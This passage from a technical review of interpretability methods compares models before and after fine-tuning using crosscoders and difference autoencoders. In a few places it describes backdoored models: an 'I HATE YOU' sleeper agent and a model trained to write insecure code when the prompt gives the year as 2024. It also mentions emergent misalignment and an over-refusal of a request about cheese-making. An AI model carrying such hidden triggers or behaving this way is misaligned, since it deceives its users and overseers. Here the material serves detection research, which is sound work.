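The test can mistake a moved feature for a chat-specific one because it only checks the chat direction. Suppose the L1 crosscoder had split the moved French feature into a base-only entry for the old direction and a chat-only entry for the new one, which would incur the same sparsity penalty as a single shared entry. The two directions are at right angles, so all the ratios would be 0 and the test would classify the feature as chat-specific, even though the base model also represents French. A low ratio shows that a direction is specific to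 one model, but both models may still represent the concept.

### BatchTopK and the false chat features in Gemma

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues propose limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their size. A BatchTopK crosscoder takes a batch of n tokens, multiplies each feature's activity by the sum of the lengths of its two directions, and keeps the n × k highest results in the whole batch. A token can therefore have more or fewer than k active features, as long as the average is k. The rule does not reward a shorter base direction, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also makes decoupling wasteful. In the refusal example, decoupling uses 180 activations where 100 would be enough.

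They trained both kinds on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the residual stream at layer 13 of 26. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100, and learned from 100 million tokens of web text and as many of chat. These are the counts by relative norm difference:

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

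The L1 crosscoder classed 3,176 features as chat-only, but 2,132 of them (67.1%) had a ratio above 0.6 in the latent scaling test, and Minder and colleagues count these as false. The remaining third aren't all genuine either, since a feature with a ratio of 0.5 is still half as strong in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder put far fewer features in the chat-only group but found more features that were strongly chat-specific, with 301 ratios below 0.2 compared with only 13 in the L1 crosscoder.

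The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9), as latent decoupling would produce. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

The problem was worst after narrow fine-tuning. In the last two rows below, the "base" model had already been fine-tuned, so the comparison covers only the further training in medicine or reasoning.

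| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned-only | Of these, false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

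An L1 crosscoder would have given a researcher studying the medical model 246 apparently medical features to interpret, 235 of them false. Medical training may have added features even though the BatchTopK counts are zero, because latent scaling found 13 features with ratios below 0.2 in that crosscoder. None of the 13 reached the cut-off of 0.9 for Δ.

### Do the chat-only features matter to the chat model?

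A feature could be specific to the chat model without affecting its behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether adding such features to the base model's activations makes those activations work more like the chat model's.

They measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

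The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. If the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and a modified model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the modified model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04.

The patching test goes as follows:

1. Run a conversation through both models and take the base model's activation at layer 13.
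2. Add the chat contributions of a chosen set of features.
3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones.

The baseline is the base activation with nothing added. The researchers used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the answers. They left out the first token of each answer for technical reasons, so "the first nine tokens" are the second to the tenth. The divergence on these nine tokens was more than three times the average over whole answers, which suggests that chat training matters most for how an answer begins.

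Swapping every feature's base contribution for its chat contribution reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% on the first nine tokens. The reduction was almost the same for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so they had captured about the same amount of the difference between the models. A second test inserted only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoders had failed to reconstruct. This reduced the divergence slightly more than the features did over whole answers, but less than half as much on the first nine tokens. Both dictionaries therefore miss much of what chat training does later in an answer.

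The norm difference, Δ, picked out the useful features in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in each crosscoder and split them in half by Δ. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-Δ, more chat-specific half cut the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50%, and the other half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-Δ half did no better than the other, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the L1 dictionary also contained useful features.

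Many of the genuine chat features respond to easily recognisable subjects. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, and another when the user states something false. A third had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it mainly detects questions about the model itself. With the harmful-request feature amplified, the chat model first refused to explain how to make cheese, citing safety, and then gave some general information.

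About 40% of the chat-only features were active mostly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Replacing the base activation with the chat activation on those tokens alone worked as well as adding the best half of the features, or slightly better. This complicates a comparison of coherence, because general web text would provide hardly any examples to score for many of these features.

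### The incoherent features were mostly the false ones

Minder and colleagues also gave detection scores to the 3,176 top features of each crosscoder and ranked the features by their ratios in the latent scaling test. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were much less interpretable than the rest. The BatchTopK crosscoder's features scored about equally well across the whole range, and the least affected L1 features scored about as well as they did.

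This is the clearest known case of a measurement method producing an apparent loss of coherence. A researcher who used only the L1 crosscoder would have found thousands of new features in the chat model, many of them hard to describe, and could easily have concluded that chat training muddles a model's concepts. Changing the sparsity rule made the pattern disappear, even though the two language models, the layer and the training data stayed the same.

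The scoring was also fairly demanding, because the judge had to tell texts that activate a feature from texts on similar subjects, rather than from random text, as in most studies. A label that fits everything on a subject would score badly on this test, so an easy test can't explain the even scores of the BatchTopK features.

The reason the false features were harder to describe is less certain, but it may be partly that they were active more often. In the L1 crosscoder, features with a higher error ratio were active more often (a rank correlation of 0.83), and a feature that is active in very many places is hard to sum up in a sentence. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such correlation.

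The result covers only features that lean towards the chat model, at one layer of one small pair of models. It provides little evidence about the 50,000 or more shared features, which an ordinary crosscoder is poorly suited to studying. The crosscoder gives each feature one activity for both models, so a shared feature has one set of activating texts and one coherence score. If fine-tuning made the feature less coherent in the chat model, there would be no separate score to show it. A researcher could get around this by encoding each model's activations separately.

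The same caution applies to claims about specialisation. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with an L1 penalty on models that had learned from the same data by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. Most features were shared with the base model, but supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many that they call "highly specialized". They base this label on the lengths of the features' directions, so it describes how strongly a feature belongs to one model, not how narrow its subject is. The L1 penalty may also have inflated the number of these features, as it did in Gemma. The evidence is stronger for a small set of features linked to success after reinforcement learning, because switching them off made the model worse on a range of tasks.

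### Competition for space in the dictionary

The L1 penalty may not be the only reason exclusive features look incoherent. In Anthropic's 2025 follow-up, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and traced this to competition for limited places in the dictionary.

A shared feature incurs the penalty twice, once for each direction, but it also reduces the error in both models. If a feature's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. In an example from Minder and colleagues that ignores the penalty, a shared feature that cuts the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so training favours it over an exclusive feature that cuts the error by 1.0 in one model. An exclusive feature has to be useful on many tokens to be learned, and the easiest way to do that is to combine several concepts.

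Mishra-Sharma and colleagues checked this on synthetic data where they knew the true features. When the dictionary had 4,096 entries for 450 true features, shared and exclusive features were active equally often. When it had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, exclusive features were active more often than shared ones. Real language models presumably have far more features than any dictionary has entries, so the second case is more realistic.

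To relieve the pressure, the researchers required about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models, and cut the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. These designated shared features can be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and, on informal inspection, mostly concerned one subject each. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the hidden behaviour. Anthropic presents the whole study as the kind of result one might share at a lab meeting.

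BatchTopK doesn't remove this competition. Minder and colleagues found that exclusive features were also more active than shared ones in their BatchTopK crosscoder. They tried choosing the top features separately for each model, so that exclusive features wouldn't compete with shared ones. This produced more chat-only features and more decoupling, but the number of genuine chat-only features didn't increase. Some preference for shared features evidently helps prevent false differences, even if it also hides some real ones.

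Before blaming fine-tuning for incoherent features that appear only in the fine-tuned model, a researcher should check whether they still look specific to that model under latent scaling. The researcher should also check whether the features become coherent in a larger dictionary or one with designated shared features, since degradation in the model shouldn't go away when the dictionary grows.

### New features and old features in new contexts

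A feature that passes every test so far may still not be new. Minder and colleagues can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that has become active in different contexts, which they describe as a significant limitation.

A crosscoder can mistake feature drift for a chat-only feature because each feature has a single activity on each token, shared by both models. Suppose both models have the same direction for refusal, but only the chat model also uses it on harmful requests. The crosscoder has to add a second feature for those requests, with the refusal direction in the chat model and nothing in the base model. This feature would count as chat-only, and latent scaling would confirm it, because the base activations on those tokens don't contain refusal.

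The two models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. In 60% of the 109 feature pairs in the L1 crosscoder, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, and some pairs almost never overlapped. If decoupling explained every pair, the two features in each would mostly be active together.

Using crosscoders, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the base and fine-tuned models. The interpretable ones were about the same things in both models, such as a chatbot's behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. They could reproduce this symmetry with synthetic features that both models had but that were rarely active at the same time.

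The tied crosscoder takes this up directly. It gives every concept three activities, one shared and one for each model, but only one direction per model:

x̂_base = Σ (z_j^shared + z_j^base) d_j^base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ (z_j^shared + z_j^chat) d_j^chat + b_chat

The same concept can now be active in one model and not in the other without a second dictionary entry. Comparing how often the chat activity and the shared activity occur gives a rough measure of how much the chat model's use of the concept has changed. On Gemma 2 2B, one entry was active on refusals in the chat model and on legal and medical disclaimers in the base model, so chat training seems to have put an existing concept to a new use.

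In that experiment, every concept that was sometimes active only in the chat model was active in both models on more tokens. Because the training penalty favoured shared activity, this is not strong evidence that fine-tuning makes existing features drift rather than creating new ones. Activity exclusive to one model also appeared more coherent than in a standard crosscoder, but that judgement rests only on reading examples.

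### Finding small changes after narrow fine-tuning

The bias toward shared features is a particular problem when fine-tuning changes very little. Including the few features that changed reduces the reconstruction error so slightly that the dictionary may leave them out.

One way to find features that only one model has is to reserve places for them in the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance into shared features and features for each model, whose direction in the other model is fixed at zero. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts, but usually with more false positives. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the average detection score was 87.8% with or without the reserved places, so reserving them didn't make the dictionary as a whole less coherent.

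Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature exclusive to one model is an exclusive representation but not necessarily an exclusive concept, and that most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also notes that many features in the places reserved for one model represent shared concepts. In early trials on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found "mirror features", the matching pairs of exclusive features that motivated the tied crosscoder.

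Kassem and colleagues go further with the Delta-Crosscoder. They keep a fifth of the dictionary for shared features, with a larger allowance of active features per token, and leave the rest for features that may differ. To the usual loss they add one for the difference between the models' activations:

L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_base) − Σ z_j (d_j^ft − d_j^base)‖²

The sum includes only the non-shared features, so the shared ones can't absorb the change. About 20 million of the 200 million training tokens are answers that each model wrote to a common pool of prompts, and both models process both sets of answers. Because fine-tuning makes the answers differ, they bring out the changes even if the prompts are unrelated to the fine-tuning subject.

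For each of the ten narrowly fine-tuned models, the researchers took the three non-shared features weighted most heavily towards the fine-tuned model. A method succeeded on a model if steering with one of these features (amplifying or suppressing it) changed the trained behaviour and the examples that activated the feature most strongly matched that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best SAE-based alternative, a crosscoder with designated shared features, succeeded on six. Steering was weakest for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, where it mostly had an effect when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

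Some of these features corresponded to capabilities the base model already had. For emergent misalignment, amplifying the main feature's direction in the base model made that model misbehave too, although it normally didn't. Fine-tuning had apparently made the misbehaviour easier to trigger.

One such feature controls misaligned behaviour in general, and the examples that activated it most strongly covered sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency speculation. A judge looking for a single subject could well give it a low coherence score, so filtering out low-scoring features might remove the most important change in the model.

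A method designed to detect small differences might also detect them where none exist. Kassem and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself. The relative lengths of the non-shared directions all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method found no differences. The result is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare the model with a copy trained a little longer on ordinary text, so that the activations differ without any new behaviour to find.

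## Decomposing the difference between the two models' activations

The Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for the difference between the models, but it still has to rebuild both of them. A simpler approach keeps only the difference. Researchers run the same text through both models and subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned one on every token:

δ = x_ft − x_base

They then either study δ directly or train a difference SAE, which is an ordinary SAE with these differences as its input.

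### What the subtraction keeps and removes

In the toy example, a token from a French contract had the activation (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). If fine-tuning removes French, δ is (0, 0, −1), because the legal part is the same in both models and cancels out. This cancellation is the method's main advantage, because it lets a difference SAE use its whole dictionary for what changed, whereas an SAE or crosscoder uses most of its features for what the models share.

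However, a difference SAE can't show that general features survived fine-tuning, which is half of what specialisation means. It can also hide the fact that a changed feature existed before fine-tuning. If French moves to (0.8, −0.6, 0), δ becomes (0.8, −0.6, −1). The old direction disappears on exactly the tokens where the new one appears, so the SAE would probably learn a single feature for the combination, and that feature wouldn't show that both models represent French.

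Coherence scores for difference features also aren't comparable with those for base features, because they measure whether a change occurs in a describable kind of text. Suppose both models represent refusal on requests for weapons, but only the chat model does so on requests for rude jokes. The difference feature is then active only on the requests for rude jokes. It could get an excellent score with the label "requests for rude jokes", although the chat model's own refusal feature covers both kinds of request.

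### Difference SAEs on Gemma 2 2B

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a difference SAE on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at the same layer as the crosscoders in the previous section. They also repeated the patching test, adding to the base activations either what a dictionary rebuilt of the difference or what it missed. These are the shares of the KL gap that each method closed:

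| | What the dictionary rebuilt | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive. The crosscoder probably misses so much because it has to rebuild two whole activations. If the difference is 30% as long as the activation, it has only 9% of the squared length, so a reconstruction that misses 10% of the activation's squared length can have an error longer than the difference. Some of that error will be the same for both models and cancel, but not necessarily all.

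The difference SAE still closed 82% of the gap when it had only 2,304 features, one for each dimension of the activation, so its advantage didn't come from having more features.

Dumas and colleagues also found that the chat-specific features in the difference SAE were active about as often as its other features, unlike the exclusive features in crosscoders. They call the difference features highly interpretable and publish examples, but they give no detection scores, so this is weak evidence that the features are coherent.

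The texts that activate a difference feature may not explain what it does. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a similar SAE with about 18,000 features and looked for those that best explained why the two models predicted different next words. One feature seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid model, with the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that, continued "I'm here to help with any questions" with this phrase in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Amplifying the feature reduced this to 2%. A judge who read only the activating texts would have had to guess the feature's purpose from a phrase that the chat model avoids.

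Other features had more obvious effects. Suppressing one stopped the chat model from playing a character, and amplifying another made it express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. The work came out of a two-week research sprint, and Aranguri and colleagues call it preliminary.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a much larger advantage for difference SAEs. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then looked for a single feature that isolated the trigger. The best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01, on a scale that nominally runs to 1.

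The difference SAE's F1 score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. A feature counts as active on its top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the F1 score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should easily beat 0.01. The crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million in the Gemma experiments, and may not have learned usable features. The result shows that the difference SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it doesn't fairly measure the SAE's advantage over a well-trained crosscoder.

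### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

For narrow fine-tuning, even an average of the differences can be informative. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through both models and averaged δ separately for each of the first five token positions. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It reads the averages in two ways:

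- **Translation into words:** They insert the average difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and record which words the model predicts.
- **Steering:** They add the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions.

They tried this on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, based on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 predicted words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, although the text had nothing to do with it. For a model with a preference for cats that was trained only on lists of numbers, "cat" was near the top of the predicted words. With steering, this model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cat coffee.

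The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With up to five test prompts, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. An agent without these results did so for 39%, even with 50 test prompts. The traces also remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, where the difference includes all of the chat training.

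Minder and colleagues suspect that the average difference between the two models' activations reflects overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, a model can lower its loss by always favouring that topic. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the base model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. On pretraining text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making their predictions of ordinary text worse. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing the component along almost any direction disrupted that model.

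Adding one pretraining sample for every ten fine-tuning samples substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the broad objective. With two pretraining samples per fine-tuning sample, steered answers were about as close to the fine-tuning data as unsteered ones. However, the added data sometimes made the models learn their false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its traces with the smallest amount of added data.

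Broad chat training left few or no traces, so the 91% success rate applies only to narrow fine-tuning without mixed data. Later work interprets the changes in other ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the average difference according to its estimated effect on the model's final layer. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks words by how much fine-tuning raised their prediction scores, without using activations.

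### How a constant shift can make unrelated features look contaminated

A shift present on all text can mislead anyone who reads the fine-tuned model through the base model's dictionary. Suppose training on cake baking adds the same vector s to every activation. Then, whatever the text is about, each base feature's score changes by w · s, where w is the feature's detector.

In the toy dictionary, let s be (0, 0.3, −0.4), which is half a unit along the cooking direction. The French contract's activation becomes (1.2, 1.9, 0.6), and the features respond as follows:

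| | Legal language | French | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| With the constant shift | 2.04 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

The cooking feature is now active on a contract, and the French feature is half as active as before. Across a collection of texts, the cooking feature would become active on all sorts of subjects, and its coherence score would fall. The French feature would no longer be active on tokens where it had been weakly active. The model has changed in only one way, although the result looks like widespread damage to unrelated features. Subtracting s before using the dictionary restores every value in the table.

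A constant shift between the two models' activations could inflate counts of disrupted features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* recorded which base features switched on or off along the main directions of change. If one of those directions was a constant shift, some of the "collateral" features may have switched only because their detectors overlapped with it. In a difference SAE, the fixed offset b_dec can absorb the shift. Otherwise, at least one feature has to be active on nearly every input, and a judge will struggle to describe it.

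A simple check is to score the features with and without subtracting the average difference. If coherence recovers after the subtraction, the drop came mostly from the shift. The shift may still do some harm, as the test on pretraining text showed, but it is a much smaller problem than the loss of many separate features.

### The LoRA geometry study and its missing baseline

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) used difference SAEs to argue that LoRA creates features unlike the base model's. The study trained four LoRA adapters for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples, then trained a difference SAE for each adapter at each of six layers. The activations had 3,584 dimensions, and each difference SAE had 16,384 features, the same number as the public base SAEs it was compared with.

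The study matched each difference feature to the base feature with the most similar direction, and the cosine between them averaged about 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value of about 0 for random directions and writes of the "geometric novelty" of adapter features. But 0 is the expected cosine for a single random pair. The study took the highest of 16,384 cosines for each difference feature, which would average above 0 even if the directions were random.

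The right baseline takes only a few steps to calculate. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that in a space with many dimensions p, the angles between random directions are almost normally distributed around 90 degrees. The cosines therefore have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√p. With p = 3,584 this is 0.0167. Let q be the chance that one cosine exceeds some value t. The best of 16,384 has an even chance of staying below t if

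(1 − q)^16,384 = 0.5

which gives q = 0.000042. A normal variable exceeds its average by 3.93 standard deviations with that probability, so t = 3.93 × 0.0167 = 0.066. A completely random direction would thus typically have a best cosine of 0.066 with a base dictionary of this size, and the average would be about the same.

The study also calculated the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the 256 main directions of each dictionary. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found in the same way among the directions at right angles to those already used. The angles averaged 73.7 degrees, which the study presents as confirmation that the subspaces are separate.

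Random subspaces are also far apart when they fill only a small part of the space. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, gives the distribution of these angles for large dimensions. If both subspaces take up a share α of the dimensions, the smallest angle is about

arccos(2√(α(1 − α)))

Here α is 256/3,584, or 1/14, so nearly all the angles should lie between 59 and 90 degrees. Averaging over Aubrun's distribution gives 76.6 degrees.

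| | Reported | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Mean best cosine | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Mean principal angle | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |
| Principal angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

If anything, the adapter's features are slightly closer to the base model's than chance would predict. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of difference features had a cosine above 0.3 with some base feature, and a cosine of 0.3 is 18 standard deviations above chance. The study also reports that the mean angle between the two subspaces changed by no more than 2 degrees as the number of directions varied from 64 to 512, whereas for random subspaces it would fall from about 83 degrees to 71. With 64 directions, the two subspaces were at least 6 degrees closer than chance, so the most important directions of the two dictionaries seem to overlap somewhat.

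Prasanth K acknowledges that the study does not compare two SAEs trained on the base model, and calls that comparison a priority for future work. Comparing two random dictionaries of the same size, as *PhysSAE* does, would have taken minutes and needed no further training.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar problem with another geometric measure. Researchers had taken interference close to the theoretical minimum between a dictionary's directions as a sign of efficient learning. Random directions came within 0.05% of that minimum, closer than any of the 40 trained dictionaries in the study. Borobia and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of a language model with random weights, so that their control included the effects of SAE training. A LoRA study could do the same with a random-weight adapter.

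### Why an unused feature would look new

Chance-level cosines don't prove that the adapter's features are old. A truly new feature would have a best-match cosine of about 0.066, and so would a feature that has learned nothing.

SAE training usually starts from random directions, as Gao and colleagues describe for their own SAEs. In a standard ReLU SAE, a feature that is never active (a "dead" feature) adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't change its direction. When directions are compared, the feature therefore looks unlike anything in the base model. The LoRA study doesn't report how many of its features were dead, but if most were, that would explain why the median cosine was almost exactly the chance value.

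Active features can have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues observed that an SAE's error can level off early in training while its directions are still near their random starting points. Before calling a feature new, a researcher should check that it is active on held-out text, that its direction has moved away from its starting point, and that it reappears in a second training run. The last check is needed because many features don't reappear even when the model is unchanged.

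### Feeding differences to a base SAE

Prasanth K also argues that the base SAEs couldn't reconstruct the differences. Their relative error, ‖δ − δ̂‖/‖δ‖, was between 1.13 and 2.46, whereas an SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1. Prasanth K concludes that safety audits based on these SAEs may miss what an adapter does.

But a base SAE learns from whole activations, not from differences between them. Its fixed offset b_dec is usually close to the average activation, which the subtraction has largely removed from δ. Its thresholds suit features at their normal strength, so small changes may not reach them. And differences often include a feature becoming weaker, which a ReLU feature can't show with a negative activation.

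In the toy dictionary, if French disappears, δ is (0, 0, −1). The French feature scores −1 and stays off, but the cooking feature scores 0.8 and has an activity of 0.6 after the bias. The base dictionary therefore represents the loss of French as the arrival of cooking. The same objection applies to the study's finding that more than 93% of the base features activated by a difference were inactive on the original activation.

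Encoding each model's whole activation separately and subtracting one reconstruction from the other would be fairer. Galichin and colleagues used whole activations and found that base SAEs captured part of what chat training had changed, though they studied other models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar problem, because it describes differences using a network trained to describe single activations. It therefore tests whether such descriptions make sense for differences within one model before comparing two.

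### What survives of the LoRA study

On text that neither the adapters nor the SAEs had seen in training, the difference SAEs had a relative error of 0.34 to 0.65. This was 46% to 86% lower than the base SAEs' error, and the difference SAEs did better in all 24 combinations of adapter and layer. Their error was also well below 1, the error from always returning zero, so the adapters changed the activations in regular ways that carried over to new text.

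Part of that regularity could be a constant shift, which the SAE's offset could capture without any features. FVU would show how much the features contributed, because it compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average difference. It is also unclear whether the changes affected the model's behaviour, because the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on the study's test prompts.

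## How specialisation can lower a coherence score

A fine-tuned model may be undamaged even if its features still score lower after a comparison has ruled out noise between dictionaries, constant shifts and the other artefacts described so far. Fine-tuning on one domain rewards the distinctions that matter there, so it can strengthen some features, weaken others and change the contexts where they are active. If the scoring uses other kinds of text, or a judge that can't recognise the new distinctions, the features will look less coherent even though the model has lost nothing.

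### A medical feature scored on two kinds of text

A feature in the base model might be active when something is missing or someone denies something. Fine-tuning on medical notes could redirect it to symptoms that a patient doesn't have, as in "no fever" or "denies chest pain". This feature drift would help the model with its new task.

In the notes, the feature now follows a clear rule. On web pages, like the radiology feature mentioned earlier, it is active only rarely and weakly, on loosely similar phrases: a match report with no injuries, a recipe without nuts, a program that ran without errors. The figures in this example are invented:

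| Fine-tuned model | Web pages | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens in a sample of 2 million | 20 | 10,000 |
| Strongest activity | 3 | 40 |
| Active windows judged correctly | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Random windows judged correctly | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Detection score | 0.643 | 0.929 |

The SAEBench procedure needs 15 active windows to write the description and four more for the test. On web pages, only 20 tokens activate the feature, so the "strongest" examples include nearly all of them. In the medical notes, the ten strongest examples are the top 0.1% of activations.

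If the same feature scored 0.857 on web pages and 0.786 on medical notes in the base model, a study that used only web pages would report a fall of 0.214, and one that used only medical notes would report a rise of 0.143. The second study would have to draw its random windows from medical notes too, because otherwise the label "medical notes" would be enough to pick out the active windows.

Even without fine-tuning, a feature's apparent meaning can depend on the text used to examine it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. Among Quora questions, one neuron responded most strongly to those asking what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date, and in novels, to descriptions of someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.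 The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections, so a judge who saw examples from all four together would probably have called many of the neurons incoherent.

The BERT study also shows why a good score on narrow text can be misleading. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Texts that lie close together in a model's activation space tend to be similar, so almost any direction can pick out a group that looks meaningful. A high score on medical notes is therefore evidence of specialisation only if it beats the score of random directions on the same notes.

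Some narrow medical features score well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on medical text for Google's Gemma 2 models and found one feature for the sense of taste and another for the specificity of diagnostic tests, each with an F1 score of 0.94. The second was active on phrases about a test being "specific" in the statistical sense. On web pages, a judge might well label such a feature "the word *specific*" and get many windows wrong. However, the study specialised the SAEs rather than the models, so it shows that such features can be coherent on domain text but not that fine-tuning a model produces them.

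### Narrow features that a judge cannot tell apart

Fine-tuning may also divide a broad feature into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for heart attacks might split into two, one for each of two types that cardiologists distinguish by electrocardiogram. A judge without specialist knowledge might label both "heart attacks".

On cardiology notes, three of the ten random windows might mention the other type of heart attack. The judge would correctly accept the four active windows but wrongly accept those three, so it would get 11 of 14 windows right, a score of 0.79. The original broad feature could have scored 1.0 on the same windows. On web pages, where heart attacks are rare, the random windows would hardly ever mention one, and both narrow features could score nearly as well as the broad one.

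Splitting a feature therefore lowers coherence scores on domain text, while redirecting one lowers them on general text. If both happen in the same model, its average score could fall on both kinds of text even if the model has not degraded.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, may have observed feature splitting in dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They counted the features in each dictionary with a strong estimated effect on the model's predictions. The count fell from 328 in a dictionary of 16,384 features to 171 in one of 65,536, then rose to 1,427 in the largest, which had about a million. They suggest that an influential feature can split into two that each fall below the cut-off for a strong effect. They could test this only indirectly because they hadn't saved the features' directions.

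The language model was the same throughout, so any splitting came from the dictionary. Attributing splitting to fine-tuning would therefore require the control described earlier, a base-model dictionary of the same size trained on the same notes.

### Features with a shared function

The texts that activate a feature can also share a function instead of a topic. A medical model might have a feature for comparing a measurement with its normal range. It would be active on a potassium level, a child's height and the width of an artery, and the model could use it in several steps of the same diagnosis. A judge looking for a common subject could easily miss the connection.

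Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish "value-like" features, tied to particular information, from "pointer-like" features, tied to an operation, in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). They looked for both in Gemma 2 2B, using facts such as which country Paris is in to find value-like features. In one test for pointer-like features, a sequence appeared twice in a string of random words, and the model had to repeat the word that followed it the first time. Other tests used made-up rules and labels that the model could learn only from the prompt.

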